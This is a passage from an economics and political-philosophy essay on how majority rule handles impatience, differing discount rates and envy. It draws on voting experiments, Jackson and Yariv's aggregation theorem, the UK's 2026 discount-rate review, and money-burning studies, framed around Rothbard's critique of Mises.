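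In this game the participants knew the limit exactly, whereas fishermen and governments rarely do. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with a limit of 40, but told some groups only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. With a vote, groups left a full pool 87.5 per cent of the time when they knew the limit and 84.6 per cent when they did not. Without a vote, the figures were 16.7 and 23.1 per cent. The whole experiment had only 40 pools, so small differences mean little, but the effect of voting is too large to be explained by chance.

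Balmford and colleagues also separated the effect of counting votes from any effect voting had on what people chose. They took the amounts people had chosen without a vote and calculated what would have happened if the median had applied to everyone. The table shows how often groups left a full pool in these simulations.

| Choices and rule | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Choices made without a vote, each person takes their own amount | 19.1% | 8.1% |
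| The same choices, but everyone takes the median | 32.8% | 55.8% |
| Choices made in a vote, everyone takes the median | 90.3% | 78.3% |

When people knew the limit, the vote worked mostly by changing what they chose, but when they didn't know it, most of the gain came from stopping a greedy minority.

Groups can also show restraint without voting. In *When money is not enough* (Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026), groups of four drew on a pool for ten rounds. Each participant could take 11, 5 or 0 per cent of it per round, and the remainder then grew by 30 per cent. The pool grew slowly if everyone always took 5 per cent, but shrank from 100 units to about 4 if everyone always took 11 per cent. Some groups were told that another group would inherit the pool if at least 20 units remained. Knowing this raised the chance of leaving enough by about 21 percentage points, across two studies with more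 than 2,200 participants in total. Paying people a third more for taking the moderate amount had no clear effect on that chance by itself.

Only the groups with successors saw after each round whether they were above 20 units, so the visible target may explain part of the difference. Testori and Lo Iacono think earlier groups without a vote failed so often because the limits were harsh. In their own experiment, participants could use up four fifths of the original pool and still leave enough, while those in the 2014 experiment had to leave half.

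### A vote that did not

The result was quite different in Japan. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, put 144 students into groups of three, which decided one after another by majority vote. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Each time a group took the larger amount, both options fell by 900 yen for every later group. The first five groups would have received 13,500 yen in total if they had always chosen the smaller amount, but 9,000 yen if they had always chosen the larger. With one vote each, the groups chose the smaller amount only about 9 per cent of the time.

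This was not because later groups gained less relative to what the first group gave up. In Japan, a first group that gave up 900 yen saved 900 for each of up to five later groups. In the American game, a group that gave up 50 units left 50 for each later group that showed the same restraint, and on average four more groups followed. But taking too much destroyed the American pool at once, while in Japan it only made the next group somewhat poorer, which is easier to excuse. The Americans could also take 10 or 11 units and still feel moderate, while the Japanese students had to choose between two amounts. Katsuki and Hizen offer both differences as explanations. The American study also used online workers rather than students, and the stakes were higher in Japan.

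Whatever made the students less generous, the vote could not correct it, because voting exaggerates the preference that most people already have. If each of three voters has a 25 per cent chance of choosing restraint, a majority chooses it about 16 per cent of the time, so the vote makes things worse for the next group. In the American game, most people were willing to hold back, and the vote let them control the rest. Majority voting therefore had the same effect in both experiments, but the share of people willing to hold back for others differed.

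The participants in these experiments all received their own money on the same day, whatever they chose, and gave up part of it for strangers. The experiments measure how much people care about those who come later, so they provide no evidence on how someone like Rothbard's original voter weighs his own old age.

### Asking people about several dates

An adviser who suspects that a majority is being short-sighted can begin by asking more questions. Besides asking the households whether they want the subsidy, the adviser can ask what they want their situation to be next year, in ten years and in thirty, and what they would give up at one date to have more at another. The adviser can also ask older people in a similar position what they now wish they had chosen. The savings survey suggests why these questions are useful, since most of those employees had a goal for later life that was not apparent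 from their behaviour.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what to do when people's answers at different times conflict. Averaging the answers over a lifetime gives each year equal weight, which amounts to temporal neutrality. Following today's answers brings back the impatience. In some cases the adviser can avoid the choice by checking whether a policy has majority support at each date. If the households want the subsidy now but expect to wish in ten years that they had refused it, the adviser should report that the policy passes by today's goals and fails by later ones.

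### Binding later decisions

People who expect to be tempted can limit their own future choices, as the bank customers in the Philippines did, and groups can do the same. In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, Halali and Perez (2025) let participants in a game about a shared pool commit later groups to preserving it. Many did so although it cost them something. More pools survived, and later groups tended to keep using the commitment.

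A binding commitment fits the majority standard well when people bind themselves to their own considered plan. It fits badly when one generation binds another, because later people may have good reasons for wanting something else. If a majority may bind its successors to preserve a forest, it may also bind them to its religion or its debts. But a commitment that later people can easily undo protects little. Germany wrote a strict limit on government borrowing into its constitution in 2009, and in 2025 a two-thirds majority in parliament loosened it to pay for defence and infrastructure. A rule like this stops a slim majority from acting on impulse but lets a large one change course. A commitment probably shouldn't restrict people who never agreed to it any more than that.

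### Votes on behalf of future people

The demographer Paul Demeny suggested in 1986 that parents should vote on their children's behalf. A similar system existed between the world wars in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco, where fathers of four or more children had a second vote. In a Japanese survey that Katsuki and Hizen describe, 68 per cent of parents with children under voting age approved of the idea, but only 32 per cent of parents whose children were older did. Proxy votes for people not yet born would extend the idea.

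Extra votes cast on behalf of later groups have achieved little in the laboratory. Katsuki and Hizen gave such a vote to either one member or all three members of each group. The share of sustainable decisions rose from 9 per cent to 15 per cent with one extra vote and 17 per cent with three. Only about half the extra votes went to the sustainable option, and people mostly used their own votes as selfishly as before.

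Giving one voter an extra vote to cast on behalf of future generations can make other voters less generous. Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015), in *Hearing the voice of future generations*, had two students in each group of three decide how much money the third, who represented the future, would get. The two voted first with one vote each, then again after one of them had received a second vote to cast on the third student's behalf. Of the 18 students who had considered the future in the first round and still had only one vote in the second, 10 switched to the option that was best for themselves. Of the 30 who had voted selfishly and then received a second vote, 16 used both votes for themselves. The overall result did not change significantly.

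Kamijo and colleagues suggest that some students may have felt less responsible for the future once somebody else had a vote for it, or may have tried to offset that vote. The numbers are small, and every student voted under the ordinary rule first, so the order may explain part of the change. Parents might also take a vote for their own children more seriously than a student takes a vote for a stranger, but the extra vote would still belong to a living person with interests of their own. Giving some voters an extra vote also breaks the condition in May's theorem that a rule should treat all voters alike, and nobody has a principled way to decide how many votes the unborn should get.

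### A spokesperson for future people

A spokesperson argues for future people while a group is still deciding. Researchers in Kochi tried this in an earlier version of the game with 3,600 and 2,700 yen, which had no vote. Groups of three discussed the decision face to face for up to ten minutes, and in some groups one member was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Koirala, Timilsina and Kotani (2021), in *Deliberative forms of democracy and intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, later used a similar game to compare voting without discussion to voting after discussion. In a further version, groups also had to leave written reasons and advice for their successors.

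| How three people decided | Share of groups that chose the smaller amount |
|---|---|
| One vote each (Katsuki and Hizen) | 9% |
| One member has an extra vote for later groups (Katsuki and Hizen) | 15% |
| One vote each (Koirala and colleagues) | 2 of 35 (6%) |
| Discussion, then a vote (Koirala and colleagues) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Discussion and written reasons for later groups, then a vote (Koirala and colleagues) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
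| Discussion without a vote (earlier experiment) | 28% |
| Discussion without a vote, one member speaks for later groups (earlier experiment) | 60% |

The spokesperson had the largest effect of any of these methods. Requiring groups to explain themselves to later groups also helped, though most still took the larger amount. Some of these groups wrote that people should think about themselves and not about others. Discussion alone produced more restraint in the earlier experiment than discussion followed by a secret ballot did in the later one. People may find it easier to be selfish on paper than in front of two others, but this is only a guess, because the experiments took place at different times with different students.

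The main objection is that a spokesperson for future people may not know what they will want. Most of them will probably want clean water and a working harbour, but it is much less clear whether they would prefer a larger nature reserve or a better railway. The spokesperson is likely to decide such questions according to personal values. The people who appoint a spokesperson can also abolish or weaken the post. Israel set up a parliamentary commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. Hungary created an independent commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's position in 2012. A spokesperson who can only argue may change what living people want but leaves the decision to them, which the majority standard allows. A veto would protect future people better, but the spokesperson could use it to overrule a majority that had listened and still wanted the money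 now.

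## Combining people who discount the future at different rates

Sixty households in the harbour town gave less weight to a loss in ten years than the other forty did. An adviser who respects both attitudes must still combine them into one decision, and the town will face similar decisions in later years. The town as a whole can keep reversing its choices even if each household is consistent over time.

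### How people discount, and how much they differ

Economists usually assume that a person values a series of benefits by the formula

*V* = *u*₀ + *δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + … = Σ *δ*ᵗ*u*ₜ

where *u*ₜ is the benefit *t* periods from now, *δ* is the person's discount factor and *V* is the present value of the whole series. This is called exponential discounting, because the delay appears as an exponent. A person who discounts in this way is time-consistent. Governments and banks usually quote a yearly discount rate *r* instead, where *δ* = 1/(1 + *r*). The impatient households' factor of 0.94 corresponds to a rate of about 6.4 per cent, and the patient households' 0.97 to about 3.1 per cent.

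The largest survey of patience is the Global Preference Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018. It covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents made five hypothetical choices between money today and a larger sum in twelve months, with each answer determining the next offer. They also rated their willingness to give something up today to benefit more later. Average patience was highest in Western Europe and the English-speaking countries, but well over four fifths of the variation was between people in the same country. Some of this variation may have causes other than patience, since people who badly need money, or doubt they will receive a later payment, also choose the smaller sum today.

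Even married couples have reasons to discount the future at different rates. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites Canadian data suggesting that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his, which gives her more reason to save.

### Two consistent people who make an inconsistent couple

Jackson and Yariv imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they get. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience 0.8. They decide by adding up their present values.

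| Option | Value to Constantine | Value to Patience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 units next period | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 units next period | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 units the period after | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

Constantine always prefers the earlier 10 units, and Patience always prefers to wait for 15. As a couple, however, they have a present bias that neither has alone. Offered 10 units now or 15 next period, they take the 10. If both options are a period further away, they plan to wait for the 15, but then take the 10 when it becomes available.

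This happens because delay shrinks Constantine's numbers faster than Patience's. For benefits available now, each of them contributes half of the total. For benefits one period away, his numbers are multiplied by 0.5 and hers by 0.8, so her share is about 62 per cent, and it keeps growing with the delay. When the date arrives, neither set of numbers is discounted, and the shares are equal again. Jackson and Yariv prove that the same thing happens whenever a group adds up its members' present values, with any positive weights, if the members value benefits alike but discount them differently. For example, if discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a benefit after *t* periods is 1/(1 + *t*). The first period of delay then reduces a benefit's value by half, but the fourth reduces the remaining value by only a fifth.

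If a thousand people each discount the future at a constant rate, but their rates differ, their average answers will look present-biased even though none of them is. An adviser therefore has to check whether the same individuals reverse their choices before telling a majority of voters that present bias is leading them to act against their own plans.

### Why an average discount factor does not solve the problem

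Giving the group a single discount factor, such as the average of its members' factors, makes the group consistent, but it can also make the group reject something that every member wants.

Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0, so only the present matters to her, and another has a factor of 1, so all periods matter equally to him. They can have 10 units in each of three periods, or 11, 4 and 16. She prefers the uneven plan because it gives her 11 units now instead of 10, and he prefers it because its total is 31 instead of 30. But at the average factor of 0.5, the uneven plan is worth 17 and the even one 17.5, so the group rejects the plan that both members want. The average gives the wrong result because the uneven plan provides less in the middle period, and neither member has a factor close enough to 0.5 for that loss to outweigh the gains in the other two.

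Jackson and Yariv's theorem says that every compromise of this kind fails. It applies to people who share a series of benefits and discount exponentially, though not all at the same rate. They may also differ in how much they enjoy a given benefit. The theorem concerns any rule that gives each possible series a collective value, varying smoothly with the benefits, and meets two conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everybody prefers one series to another, so does the rule.
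- **Time consistency.** The rule's ranking of two series stays the same if both start a period later, after an identical first period. It also doesn't depend on what happens in periods where the two series are the same.

Such a rule must use the discount factor of some member of the group. If every member has a different factor, the rule must follow only the preferences of the member whose factor it uses.

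Different groups may have different "dictators", so the result is less sinister than it sounds. A rule that always follows the person with the median discount factor meets both conditions, and many people would consider it fair. A group whose members all have the same discount factor can also average their tastes without becoming inconsistent. If there are only two periods, an average discount factor works too, because there is no middle period to take from. But the result is harsher than Arrow's theorem in one respect. Arrow showed that no rule can work for every possible combination of rankings, whereas this conflict arises within any single group whose members all differ in patience.

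### Three plans that beat one another

Majority voting, which doesn't give each plan a collective value, avoids this problem for simple choices. The harbour subsidy offers one early gain and one later loss, so the less patient households favour it and the more patient ones oppose it. The town would vote the same way if the whole offer lay forty years ahead.

Voting causes problems when plans differ at three or more dates. In an invented example, three voters with discount factors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 must choose one of three plans. Under any given plan, all three voters receive the same benefits.

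| Plan | Now | Next period | The period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 27 | 7.5 | 77.5 |

For the voter with a factor of 0.6, for example, plan A is worth 10 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.36 × 40 = 60.4. The nine present values are:

| Discount factor | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40.4 | 41.4 | 42.4 | C, B, A |
| 0.6 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 59.4 | B, A, C |
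| 0.8 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 | A, C, B |

B beats A with the votes of the two less patient voters. C beats B with the votes of the least and the most patient. A beats C with the votes of the two more patient voters. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Adding up the present values doesn't break the cycle, because each plan's total is 184.4.

The vote between B and C shows why the cycle occurs. C offers most at the beginning and the end, so it attracts both the most and the least patient voters, while the middle voter prefers B's large benefit in the middle. The option preferred by the voter with the median discount factor therefore need not win.

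Jackson and Yariv prove that plans like these always exist when there are at least three voters who differ only in patience and no majority shares the same discount factor. The proof doesn't show that real budgets often contain such plans. Cycles were very rare among candidates and parties in real elections, but nobody has made a similar count for spending plans.

### An experiment with people choosing for others

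Jackson and Yariv also tested how people decide for a group. A participant acted as a planner and chose payments for other participants, to whom the researchers had assigned different discount factors. Tokens of three colours stood for three dates, so nobody had to wait, and the value of a token depended on its owner's discount factor. Someone with a factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one.

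A planner might have to choose between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones for everybody, and then between 105 red and 160 grey. Blue tokens pay out now, red ones after one period and grey ones after two. For two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per period, the total discounted value is higher for blue than for red in the first choice (210 to 208), but higher for grey than for red in the second (142.4 to 136.5). A planner who cares only about the total would therefore take the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second.

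About three quarters of the planners were present-biased in this way, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or inconsistent in a mixed way. Slightly under a third seemed to care only about the total, while the others also disliked unequal payoffs. The planners' own impatience can't explain the inconsistency, since their own money didn't depend on the choice and nobody waited for anything; it came from trying to serve people who discounted the future at different rates.

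### Letting people's weights change over time

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that these planners never had the chance to break a plan, because each made one-off choices between fixed payments. In a proper test, a planner would choose between two series of payments and, after the first period was paid out, say which of the two remaining series they now preferred. The experiment shows only that planners treat a one-period wait differently when it lies further ahead. That difference would lead them to break a plan only if they started afresh at each date, giving everyone the same weight as before.

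They make the same objection to the theorem. It assumes that a group judges the future in the same way at every date, always counting from the present. Millner and Heal call this time invariance, and if a group gives it up, it can be consistent without following one person. The group must then change its members' weights as time passes. If person *i* starts with the weight *w*ᵢ, the weight after *t* periods has to be

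*w*ᵢ(*t*) = *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢᵗ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*δ*ⱼᵗ

Constantine and Patience start with half the weight each. After one period, he has 38 per cent of the weight and she has 62. If they can then take 10 units or wait another period for 15, waiting is worth 15 × (0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.8), or about 10.3, so they wait, as they had planned.

But Constantine gradually loses his say, as his weight falls to 9 per cent after five periods and 1 per cent after ten. The couple also has to remember when the plan began, because resetting the weights to one half would bring the reversals back.

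Millner and Heal defend the shifting weights with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who started over when they were seventy would treat the sisters as having equal claims, and so would give some of Bertha's money to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. On this view, Constantine has no complaint either, since the early decisions took his impatience fully into account.

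The defence is much weaker when new people keep arriving. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country finds enough oil to pay for public goods for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. An impatient citizen born fifty years after the discovery did not benefit from the early spending, so the argument about Ada gives no reason to ignore her. Millner and Heal think each generation is more likely to weigh its own members' opinions afresh. That describes politics well, but it means countries will keep revising the plans of earlier generations.

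Families may come closer to the consistent version. Abi Adams and colleagues studied household spending and found that a single fixed discount factor fitted the data badly, while a model with shifting weights often fitted well. Millner and Heal take this as a sign that couples remember what each partner has already had.

### Why the most patient people dominate the distant future

The economist Martin Weitzman became known for arguing that the distant future should have a much lower discount rate than the next few years. The harbour town shows how averaging people's valuations leads to this pattern. Sixty households have an annual discount factor of 0.94 and forty have a factor of 0.97, so the average present value of $1 in *t* years is 0.6 × 0.94ᵗ + 0.4 × 0.97ᵗ dollars.

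| Years from now | Average value of $1 today | Share due to the forty patient households | Discount rate for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 10 | $0.62 | 48% | 4.8% |
| 50 | $0.11 | 76% | 3.9% |
| 100 | $0.02 | 94% | 3.3% |

The impatient households value distant money at almost nothing, so nearly all of the total comes from the patient households. The town's discount rate therefore falls towards theirs as the horizon lengthens. Averaging the households' discount rates instead would give a constant rate of about 5.1 per cent, making $1 in a hundred years worth less than one cent today.

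The falling discount rate makes the town's choices inconsistent, as the couple's were. If households' valuations are added up today, the town accepts the subsidy, because $1,000 now outweighs a loss valued at $927 on average. But if the whole offer is forty years away, the gain is worth $169 on average and the loss $172, so the town plans to refuse it.

A very small minority can dominate in this way. If ninety-nine households had a discount factor of 0.94 and one had a factor of 0.99, the single household would account for more than half of the total weight given to anything more than about 89 years away. The ninety-nine give up very little by their own standards, since they hardly care what happens that far ahead, but this will not satisfy anyone who thinks a majority should decide.

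In a study published in 2001, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which rate they would use for projects against climate change. Their answers averaged about 4 per cent and varied widely. When he combined them in the same way, he got a schedule that started at about 4 per cent and fell to about 1 per cent for effects more than 75 years away. But these economists were giving their professional opinion about the right rate, and they disagreed partly about facts such as future growth. A government that lowers its distant rates because it doesn't know how fast the economy will grow may later change a plan because it has learned more about growth. The households in the harbour town differ in what they want, so nothing they learn while waiting will explain their change of plan.

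### Four rules a government could use

A government that must appraise hundreds of projects needs a rule that officials can apply. It could let people vote once on a discount rate, survey people to find the median rate, use a rate that declines with time, or choose a whole plan and commit to it.

| Rule | Does it avoid reversals? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Vote once on a rate | Yes, until the next vote | People may vote for whichever rate favours the project they want |
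| Use the median person's rate | Yes, until the median changes | A majority may oppose the plan it selects |
| Use a declining rate | No, if it always counts from today | Officials may abandon a plan although nothing has changed |
| Commit to a plan | Yes, if the commitment holds | Later people have to live with earlier people's weights |

A vote on the rate works best when nobody knows which projects it will apply to. Each voter can then support the rate closest to their own, and the median rate wins. If the voters already know the projects, the cycle can return. In the three-voter example, a factor of 0.4 selects plan C, 0.6 selects B and 0.8 selects A. Voting on the factor then amounts to voting on the plans, so 0.6 beats 0.8, 0.4 beats 0.6 and 0.8 beats 0.4.

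Taking the median from a survey avoids a vote but doesn't resolve the disagreement. In the same example, the median selects plan B, though two of the three voters prefer C. The case for using it anyway is that a majority could object similarly to any of the three plans, and the median at least gives the same answer next year.

Declining rates take more account of people who care about the distant future, but they can lead a government to reverse its plans even if it has learned nothing new. Suppose a government applies a rate of 3.5 per cent to the next 30 years and 3 per cent to the 45 years after that, and it can sell the timber from a forest for £1,000 in 50 years or £1,033 in 51. At 3 per cent, waiting the extra year is worth it, so the government plans to wait. Thirty years later, both dates fall within the 3.5 per cent period, and selling early looks better.

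Commitment prevents this, and it leads to the same decisions as Millner and Heal's shifting weights, because in both cases the group keeps judging by the totals it calculated at the start. It also has the same weakness when the group's membership changes.

### The British government's rate

Britain uses an official discount rate to compare the costs and benefits of public projects, which it changed in 2026. Until then, it used the declining schedule in the timber example, followed by 2.5 per cent for years 76 to 125. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) justified the decline by uncertainty about the values of the rate's components in the distant future. In September the Treasury announced a cut as part of plans to increase investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The chancellor confirmed in the Budget that the headline rate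 would fall from 3.5 to 3 per cent (University of York, 2026).

The Treasury had ordered an independent review because it wanted to know whether 3.5 per cent undervalued investments that pay off slowly, as HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) explains. The economists who carried it out, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended 3 per cent for the first 30 years. Both the old rate and theirs are sums of several parts:

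| Component | Old rate | Recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (impatience) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growing wealth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Possible economic disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment after comparison with bond yields and other evidence | none | +0.125% |
| Allowance for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The row on wealth assumes that an extra pound means less to richer people. If consumption per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year, future people will need the pound less than present people do. The multiplier, 1 or 1.25, measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer. The old growth figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, which Freeman and Groom considered out of date. The possibility of a severe slump lowers the discount rate, because it gives society a reason to save.

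For most projects they recommended a discount rate of 2.5 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.25 per cent for years 76 to 125. For projects whose benefits are greatest in a disaster, such as preparing for a pandemic, they proposed starting at 1.5 per cent. The government accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and it will review the rate every five years.

Half a percentage point in the discount rate makes a considerable difference over a long period. A benefit of £1,000 in 30 years is worth £356 today at 3.5 per cent and £412 at 3 per cent. In September 2026 a member of parliament asked how the change would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The government replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only the calculation of their present value had changed (UK Parliament,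 *Chagos Islands*, 2026). At a constant rate, 99 such payments have a present value of about £2.8 billion at 3.5 per cent and £3.2 billion at 3 per cent.

Impatience accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the official rate. Freeman and Groom say that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce, and they kept this figure on the basis of the best available evidence and expert opinion, rather than by asking the public how patient it is. Some experts would set it at zero and discuss fairness between generations separately. A government using the official rate can therefore overrule a majority. At 3 per cent, the harbour town's loss of $1,500 in ten years is worth $1,116 today, so the government would keep the harbour, although sixty of the hundred households want the subsidy.

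Freeman and Groom also want officials to stop testing how a project would fare at other discount rates, because they think the government should state a single best view of what benefits society. That makes sense for a treasury comparing hundreds of projects, but it hides the disagreement that matters under the majority standard. For projects that affect several generations, they propose that officials publish the undiscounted gains and losses at each date. This is more useful here because householders in the harbour town could weigh the subsidy against the later loss at their own discount rates.

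## Envy and wishes to harm others

Rothbard thought Mises could answer neither impatient voters, who want something for themselves early, nor voters who want other people to have less. In the mild version of this second objection, most people give up a little wealth to see the rich lose much more. In the extreme version, most people want to kill a small minority.

### Giving up money to narrow a gap

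Envy means wanting others to have less because they have more, even if one loses something too. Rothbard argues in Mises Daily that a majority may know what they will lose under a policy and still think relief from envy is worth the loss. He quotes the Swiss scholar William Rappard, who asked whether British voters supported very high taxes on large incomes to gain money themselves or to reduce "unwelcome and irritating social inequalities".

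Suppose ten people must choose between two policies:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Money for each of seven people | 50 | 48 |
| Money for each of the other three | 100 | 60 |
| Gap between the two groups | 50 | 12 |
| Total money | 650 | 516 |

If all ten care only about their own money, X wins by 10 to 0. If each of the seven also loses 0.1 for every unit of the gap, they score X at 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 45 and Y at 48 − 0.1 × 12 = 46.8. Y then wins by 7 to 3, although it leaves everybody with less money.

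The seven don't have to be very envious for this to happen. They prefer Y if each unit of the gap bothers them more than 1/19 as much as losing a unit of their own money. Adding up the scores would still favour X, because Y makes each of the seven better off by only 1.8 while each of the three loses 40. Mild envy can decide the outcome under the majority standard because it counts how many people prefer each option, not how much they gain or lose.

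But the seven may not be envious. Perhaps the three got their money through family connections, and the seven think the gap is unfair. If they consider each unit of an unfair gap as bad as losing 0.1 of their own money, their scores are again 45 and 46.8, and they cast the same votes.

An adviser can try to tell the two motives apart by asking more questions. People who object to unfairness should be less bothered by the gap if the three earned their money by hard work, and they should also be bothered by a similar gap between strangers in another town. Someone who is merely envious has no reason to care about the strangers. Rothbard mentions both envy and "a misplaced theory of justice" as reasons for wanting more equality. Either is enough for his argument against Mises, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to exclude envious preferences from the count.

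### Paying to destroy other people's money

In the laboratory, many people will pay to make others poorer. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people into 29 groups of four. Participants received money over ten rounds and could bet with it. Two members of each group received 130 units a round instead of 100, and later a gift of 500, because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These two ended up with about £11 on average, and the other two with about £6. Everyone could then anonymously destroy, or "burn", other members' money. Those who did so paid between 2 and 25 per cent of the amount they burned and gained no money from it.

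Most participants (62.5 per cent) paid to destroy other participants' money, and on average people lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings this way. Raising the price of destroying money made little difference until it reached 25 per cent. Richer participants generally lost more.

Zizzo and Oswald accept that either envy or a concern for fairness could explain why participants burned each other's money. The disadvantaged participants took into account whether someone had won money by betting or received it as a gift, which would not matter to people who envied only the amount. The advantaged participants may have burned money because they expected others to burn theirs. The set-up may also have encouraged burning, since participants had nothing else to do at that stage and the researchers urged them to practise on the screen.

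In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo changed the game so that only one randomly chosen person's decision took effect. This removed retaliation as a sensible motive, because if a participant's own decision counted, nobody else's did. Almost half the participants still burned money, destroying about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 48.7 per cent, because in the first experiment three people could burn the same person's money.

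People's ideas of fairness also depended on their position. Zizzo (2016) reports in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* that disadvantaged participants targeted money that others had received arbitrarily, while advantaged participants did not care how anyone had got their money. A person can therefore sincerely believe in a principle of fairness that they came to believe in because it suits them.

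Some people destroy others' money even when there is no inequality to resent. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh gave pairs of people the chance to destroy each other's earnings without gaining anything. When nobody had to fear retaliation, participants destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions. This behaviour is closer than envy to Rothbard's extreme case of wanting to kill someone, though destroying a small amount of a stranger's money in a laboratory is much less serious.

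### Does envy explain support for redistribution?

Laboratory games do not show why people vote for taxes on the rich. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues studied this question in 2017 with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain, India and Israel. Compassion, envy and the expectation of personal gain each predicted greater support for redistribution, independently of the other two. A taste for fairness, such as wanting the same rules to apply to everyone, did not predict support.

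Participants also chose between a higher tax on the rich and a lower one that would raise more money for the poor. A small minority, between 14 and 18 per cent of the American, British and Indian participants, chose the higher tax because they wanted the rich to lose more even if the poor got less.

Later researchers disagree about whether envy predicts support for redistribution. *Free to choose* describes compassion, envy and self-interest as replicated predictors. But Neerdaels, Blatz and Crusius (2026), in *Politics of Envy?*, review mixed findings, including a replication that found no significant link with envy. They suspect that some earlier researchers mistook a belief about merit for envy, because people who feel hostile envy usually also think the envied person's advantage is undeserved.

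Neerdaels and colleagues tested this in three surveys and an experiment with 4,171 participants in total. In the first survey, of 400 Americans, support for redistribution correlated at −0.51 with the belief that wealth reflects merit. Its correlation with hostile envy was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample that size. In the experiment, left-wing participants who imagined a world in which people deserve their wealth became less supportive of redistribution.

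People may not admit to envy in a survey, so the correlation of 0.08 could be too low. Envy may also lead people to decide that the rich don't deserve their money. But the experiment changed only what participants were told about merit, and their support for redistribution fell. That is hard to explain if they simply wanted the rich to have less. A majority could act as Rothbard describes, but the evidence gives little reason to assume that actual majorities that favor redistribution do.

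### When having less than others does real harm

A person can also lose from a gap without envying anyone or thinking it unfair. Suppose the ten people in the example rent homes from the same outside landlord, and every 10 units of the gap push up the rent of each of the seven by 1. After paying the extra rent, the seven have 45 under policy X and 46.8 under policy Y, so they would vote for Y even if they were purely selfish.

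The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things people can get only by outdoing others, such as the house with the best view. Making everybody richer doesn't create more houses with the best view. Someone whose income rises less than other people's may therefore lose access to such things.

Some people want a high position for its own sake. In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income. Respondents cared much less about whether they had more holiday than others. The choices were hypothetical, and some people may not have believed that prices would be the same, but the answers fit the earlier survey finding that people value out-earning others more than they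 like to admit.

A wish for high status is awkward to count in a collective decision, because one person can rise in a ranking only if another falls. Economic growth therefore cannot satisfy this wish for everyone. In a group of ten, a policy that satisfies it for seven people frustrates it for the other three. The majority standard allows such a policy, as it allows any policy that benefits most people.

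In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes envy from resentment, which involves a belief that someone has acted wrongly or that institutions are unjust. A resentful person has to be able to explain what the injustice is. But Rawls also gives a reason not to dismiss envy altogether. He thinks it can be excusable when people have so much less than others that it wounds their self-respect and nobody could reasonably expect them to overcome the feeling.

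Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their place in it, and he assumes they are not envious when they choose. He then asks whether a society based on those principles would produce so much excusable envy that people stopped supporting it. Envy may be a sign that institutions are harming people, but that doesn't mean a government should give the envious whatever they want. If the seven have lost their self-respect, better schools or more equal treatment by officials might help them more than taking 40 from each of the three.

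### Rothbard's redheads

Rothbard imagines a majority that hates redheads and wants to kill them, in a society with so few redheads that production would hardly suffer. He thinks the case is not very far-fetched, given what majorities have done in the past, and that Mises cannot object to the killing. The killers know what they are doing and would stay almost as rich as before. The long-run argument about accumulating interventions does not apply either, because killing a few redheads doesn't lead step by step to socialism.

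The Mises Institute's *Rothbard on Utilitarianism* quotes another version, in which people want to execute redheads because they believe redheads are agents of the Devil. This version is easier to answer because the belief is false, and an adviser can consider what people would want if they knew the facts. Hatred that doesn't rest on a false belief is harder to answer.

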